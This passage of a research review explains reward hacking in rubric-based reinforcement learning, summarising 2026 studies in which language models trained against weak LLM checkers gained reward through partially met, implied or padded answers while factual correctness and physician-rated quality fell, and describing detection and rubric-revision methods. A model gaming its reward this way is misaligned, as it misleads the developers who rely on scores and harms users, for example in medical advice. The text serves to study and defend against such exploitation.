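A side experiment by Zhong and colleagues gives a small, early measurement of this effect. They trained a proposer, Flan-T5-xxl, on its own highest-scoring claims. The model described groups of only four texts and scored its claims on those same texts. The validity score it gave its claims rose by 0.15, but the score from crowdworkers rose by only 0.03, so people confirmed just a fifth of the apparent gain.

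The team treats the result as preliminary evidence that such training works, and expects better checkers to narrow the gap. That is fair, since the improvement people saw was statistically significant (p = 0.02). But the method picked its training claims from the untrained model's output. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, scores new output at every step, which gives a model many more chances to find the checker's errors.

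### How training exploits a checker

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own machine-written rubric. The rubrics didn't come from preference data, but a flawed criterion affects training in the same way whatever its source.

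The team trained one model per subject with a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts didn't affect training. Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training checker had newly begun to mark as met, and calculated

exploitation rate = new credit that all three panel models reject / all new credit

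| Training checker | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, only 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts were false passes. That percentage covers all verdicts, while the exploitation rate covers only new credit, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, most of the new credit went to answers that didn't deserve it, even though the checker would be tolerable for counting how many answers satisfy a claim.

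The checker's false passes fell into three groups of similar size: answers that met only part of a criterion, answers that only implied what the criterion asked for, and answers on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The stronger checker made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often. Compound criteria caused more than a third of the false passes, which is another reason to split compound claims before adding them to a rubric.

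The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. With the weak checker, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger checker, the score was still rising when training ended. The team trained each combination only once, so another run might have peaked at a different step.

### Higher scores and worse answers

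A better checker solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

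Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics were lopsided. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. The evidence is correlational, but the explanation is plausible, because listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Descriptions of preferred answers can easily have the same slant. Searching in both directions, as Zhong and colleagues did with D5, partly remedies this, because the description then also states what rejected answers contain more often.

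*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score on criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a second set, which physicians had agreed on and training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The second set includes criteria such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. After training, the model's answers were four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

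When the reward is a sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to it as the decision to send someone to hospital, and the reminder is far easier to produce. The team showed this before any training by editing answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

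The team then trained models with the same criteria but combined them differently.

| Change to the training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| criteria added up | 26.0 |
| criteria added up, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| criteria grouped, and a group counts only if all its criteria are met | 34.9 |
| whole list judged at once | 36.7 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in scores. Changing how the criteria combine recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, so the omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues blame could explain much of the rest. A language model gave all these scores, and clinicians might rate the answers differently. The harm also depends on the task. After similar training on creative writing, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model almost every time.

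### Do better rubrics train better models?

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on about 320 prompts with complex instructions, using expert-written criteria. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. This fall isn't a sign of reward hacking, in which the training score keeps rising while quality drops.

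On 81 other prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the team had used those same prompts to pick the best of ten saved versions of the model, which tends to exaggerate the gain because the scores are noisy. When a second judge scored fresh answers from the original and chosen versions, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance, so the independent evidence of improvement is weak even with expert criteria.

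*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding loopholes in a rubric before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric until the bad answer loses points. The team wrote rubrics for 2,000 user prompts with this method and four others, then trained three models on each set of rubrics. The table shows how often each method's rubrics picked the better answer on existing benchmarks, alongside the trained models' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

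| Rubrics | Picks the better answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | – | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| written directly from the prompt | 70.1% | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| TICK | 71.0% | 17.3% | 29.2% | 42.2% |
| RocketEval | 73.0% | 18.2% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Chasing the Tail | 74.0% | 22.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

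The most accurate rubrics gave the best result for all three models, which gives some support to testing a rubric on labelled pairs before using it. Accuracy predicted the ranking of the other methods less well. On another benchmark, with scores corrected for style, two of the models trained on TICK's rubrics did slightly worse than before training. GPT-4.1 judged all the trained models, so these results don't show whether people would notice the improvement.

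Tkachenko and colleagues used their refined rubrics to train Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts. On 500 other prompts, the trained model scored 20.5% higher on physicians' criteria than it had before training. It also scored 4.5% higher than a model trained the same way on rubrics made with Shen and colleagues' method, and it still outscored that model when two other checkers scored the same answers.

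This is good evidence that one set of rubrics trains better than the other by the physicians' criteria. It is weaker evidence that the answers improved overall, because 76% of the weight in HealthBench's own criteria also rewards the presence of something, by Mahmoud and colleagues' count. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the conversation-specific HealthBench score rose while the other physician score fell sharply. A rubric and an independent test can miss the same faults, so it would help to have people compare the answers without any rubric.

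### Acting on an accurate description

A faithful description can also help developers decide what not to learn from their data. WIMHF showed that LMArena's voters strongly disliked refusals. Movva and colleagues then examined the pairs of answers behind this finding and found that the refusals were often correct, while the winning answers contained unsafe content.

They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%, and the first score was well below that, so the original labels had taught the model to favour unsafe answers. Accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics, didn't change significantly.

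The paper reports this as a 37% gain, meaning 37 percentage points. The team tested a reward model, so the result doesn't establish how much safer a chat assistant trained with it would be. The new labels also don't accurately record what voters chose. The description was useful because it accurately described a preference that the developers didn't want to teach.

### Checks during training

Tests on the original data can't show how a rubric will score answers that nobody has written yet. The company can get an early warning by editing existing answers, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did. If deleting the main point doesn't lower the score, or adding an irrelevant citation raises it a lot, the rubric needs to be fixed before training begins.

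Once training starts, the company should measure the checker's errors again on the new answers, because the old error rates no longer apply. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps. The model answers prompts unlike those used in training, and the training checker and a stronger model from another family both grade the answers. The paper tracks the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that the training checker marks as met but the stronger model rejects. It also tracks the ordinary training score, because a fix that closes the gap may only have stopped the model from learning.

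Checks have to begin early in training. In a repeat of the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, which was most of the total fall.

Two graders with the same rubric can still overlook the same omission, so the company should also compare the new answers with the preferred answers in its original data, as if it had never seen either set. A proposer that read both would notice that one set averages 23 words and the other over 300, even if the rubric didn't cover length. This comparison can also reveal changes that nobody thought to measure, such as a warning at the end of every new reply.

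The company should keep some human judgments out of training. It could ask users to choose between answers from the old and new models without telling them which is which. With 400 votes, the margin of error is about five percentage points. If the company uses these votes to choose when to stop training, it needs a separate set of votes to measure the final result, or it will repeat the problem in the Autorubric experiment.

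Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team compares how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak checker's score kept rising to the end. But this signal can't reveal a flaw in the rubric. With the stronger checker, the difference kept shrinking even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

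The company could also test its checks by adding one false criterion to a test rubric and seeing how soon they raise a warning. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, similarly plant known biases in a checker so they can identify when a model starts to exploit them.

### Revising the rubric along the way

If the checks find a problem, the company can change the rubric and continue training. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A language model examines answers during training and reports signs of reward hacking and flaws in the criteria. Another model uses these reports and a stored record of earlier problems and edits to add, delete, reword or reweight criteria. The team compared four ways of handling a rubric that applies to every prompt.

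| Rubric | Science | Medicine | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| first version, never changed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| revised during training, no record of earlier steps | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| final version of AMARIS's rubric, used from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| revised during training by AMARIS | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

Almost all of the gain comes from having a better rubric, and very little from changing it during training. The last two rows differ by at most 0.4 points, while repeated tests of a single trained model varied by about one point. A developer could therefore use one training run to find and correct the rubric's flaws, then train again from the start without changing the rubric further. The developer could also test the corrected rubric properly before using it.

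AMARIS is fairly practical to run. It processes about 2.7 million tokens per training step, but because it works in the background, it lengthened training by only about 5%. Its main weakness for preference data is that a model decides what counts as an improvement. Each edit can move the rubric further from what users chose, so the company should test every revision on held-out preference pairs.

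### Raw preferences or a readable rubric?

Given these risks, it may be simpler to skip the description and train a reward model directly on the preference pairs. This keeps information that a short text loses, such as the third of the signal that WIMHF's features missed. A reward model can also learn that sources improve answers to factual questions but make a limerick worse, without anyone stating the exception.

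But a reward model has to extrapolate too. If it was trained on answers of 80 to 600 words, its training data contains no examples of answers of 23 or 5,000 words. It can also pick up preferences that its developers would reject, as the one trained on LMArena's votes did, and they won't be visible in the single score it outputs. If users complain about very short answers, the company can delete "is shorter" from a rubric in a minute. To correct a reward model, it would first have to work out which training pairs produced the unwanted preference, which requires a description of the data.

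The experiments above don't settle which approach gives better answers, because none of them had people compare a model trained on raw preferences with one trained on a description of the same preferences. Developers can also combine the two approaches, as Wang and Xiong did, so that the rules don't have to capture everything.

Relabelling, as Movva and colleagues did, is probably the safest way to use a description of uncertain quality. The description only directs people to suspicious pairs, and the reward model still learns from the labels. An error in the description affects only the labels that somebody changes, and a person can read a thousand pairs before changing any of them.
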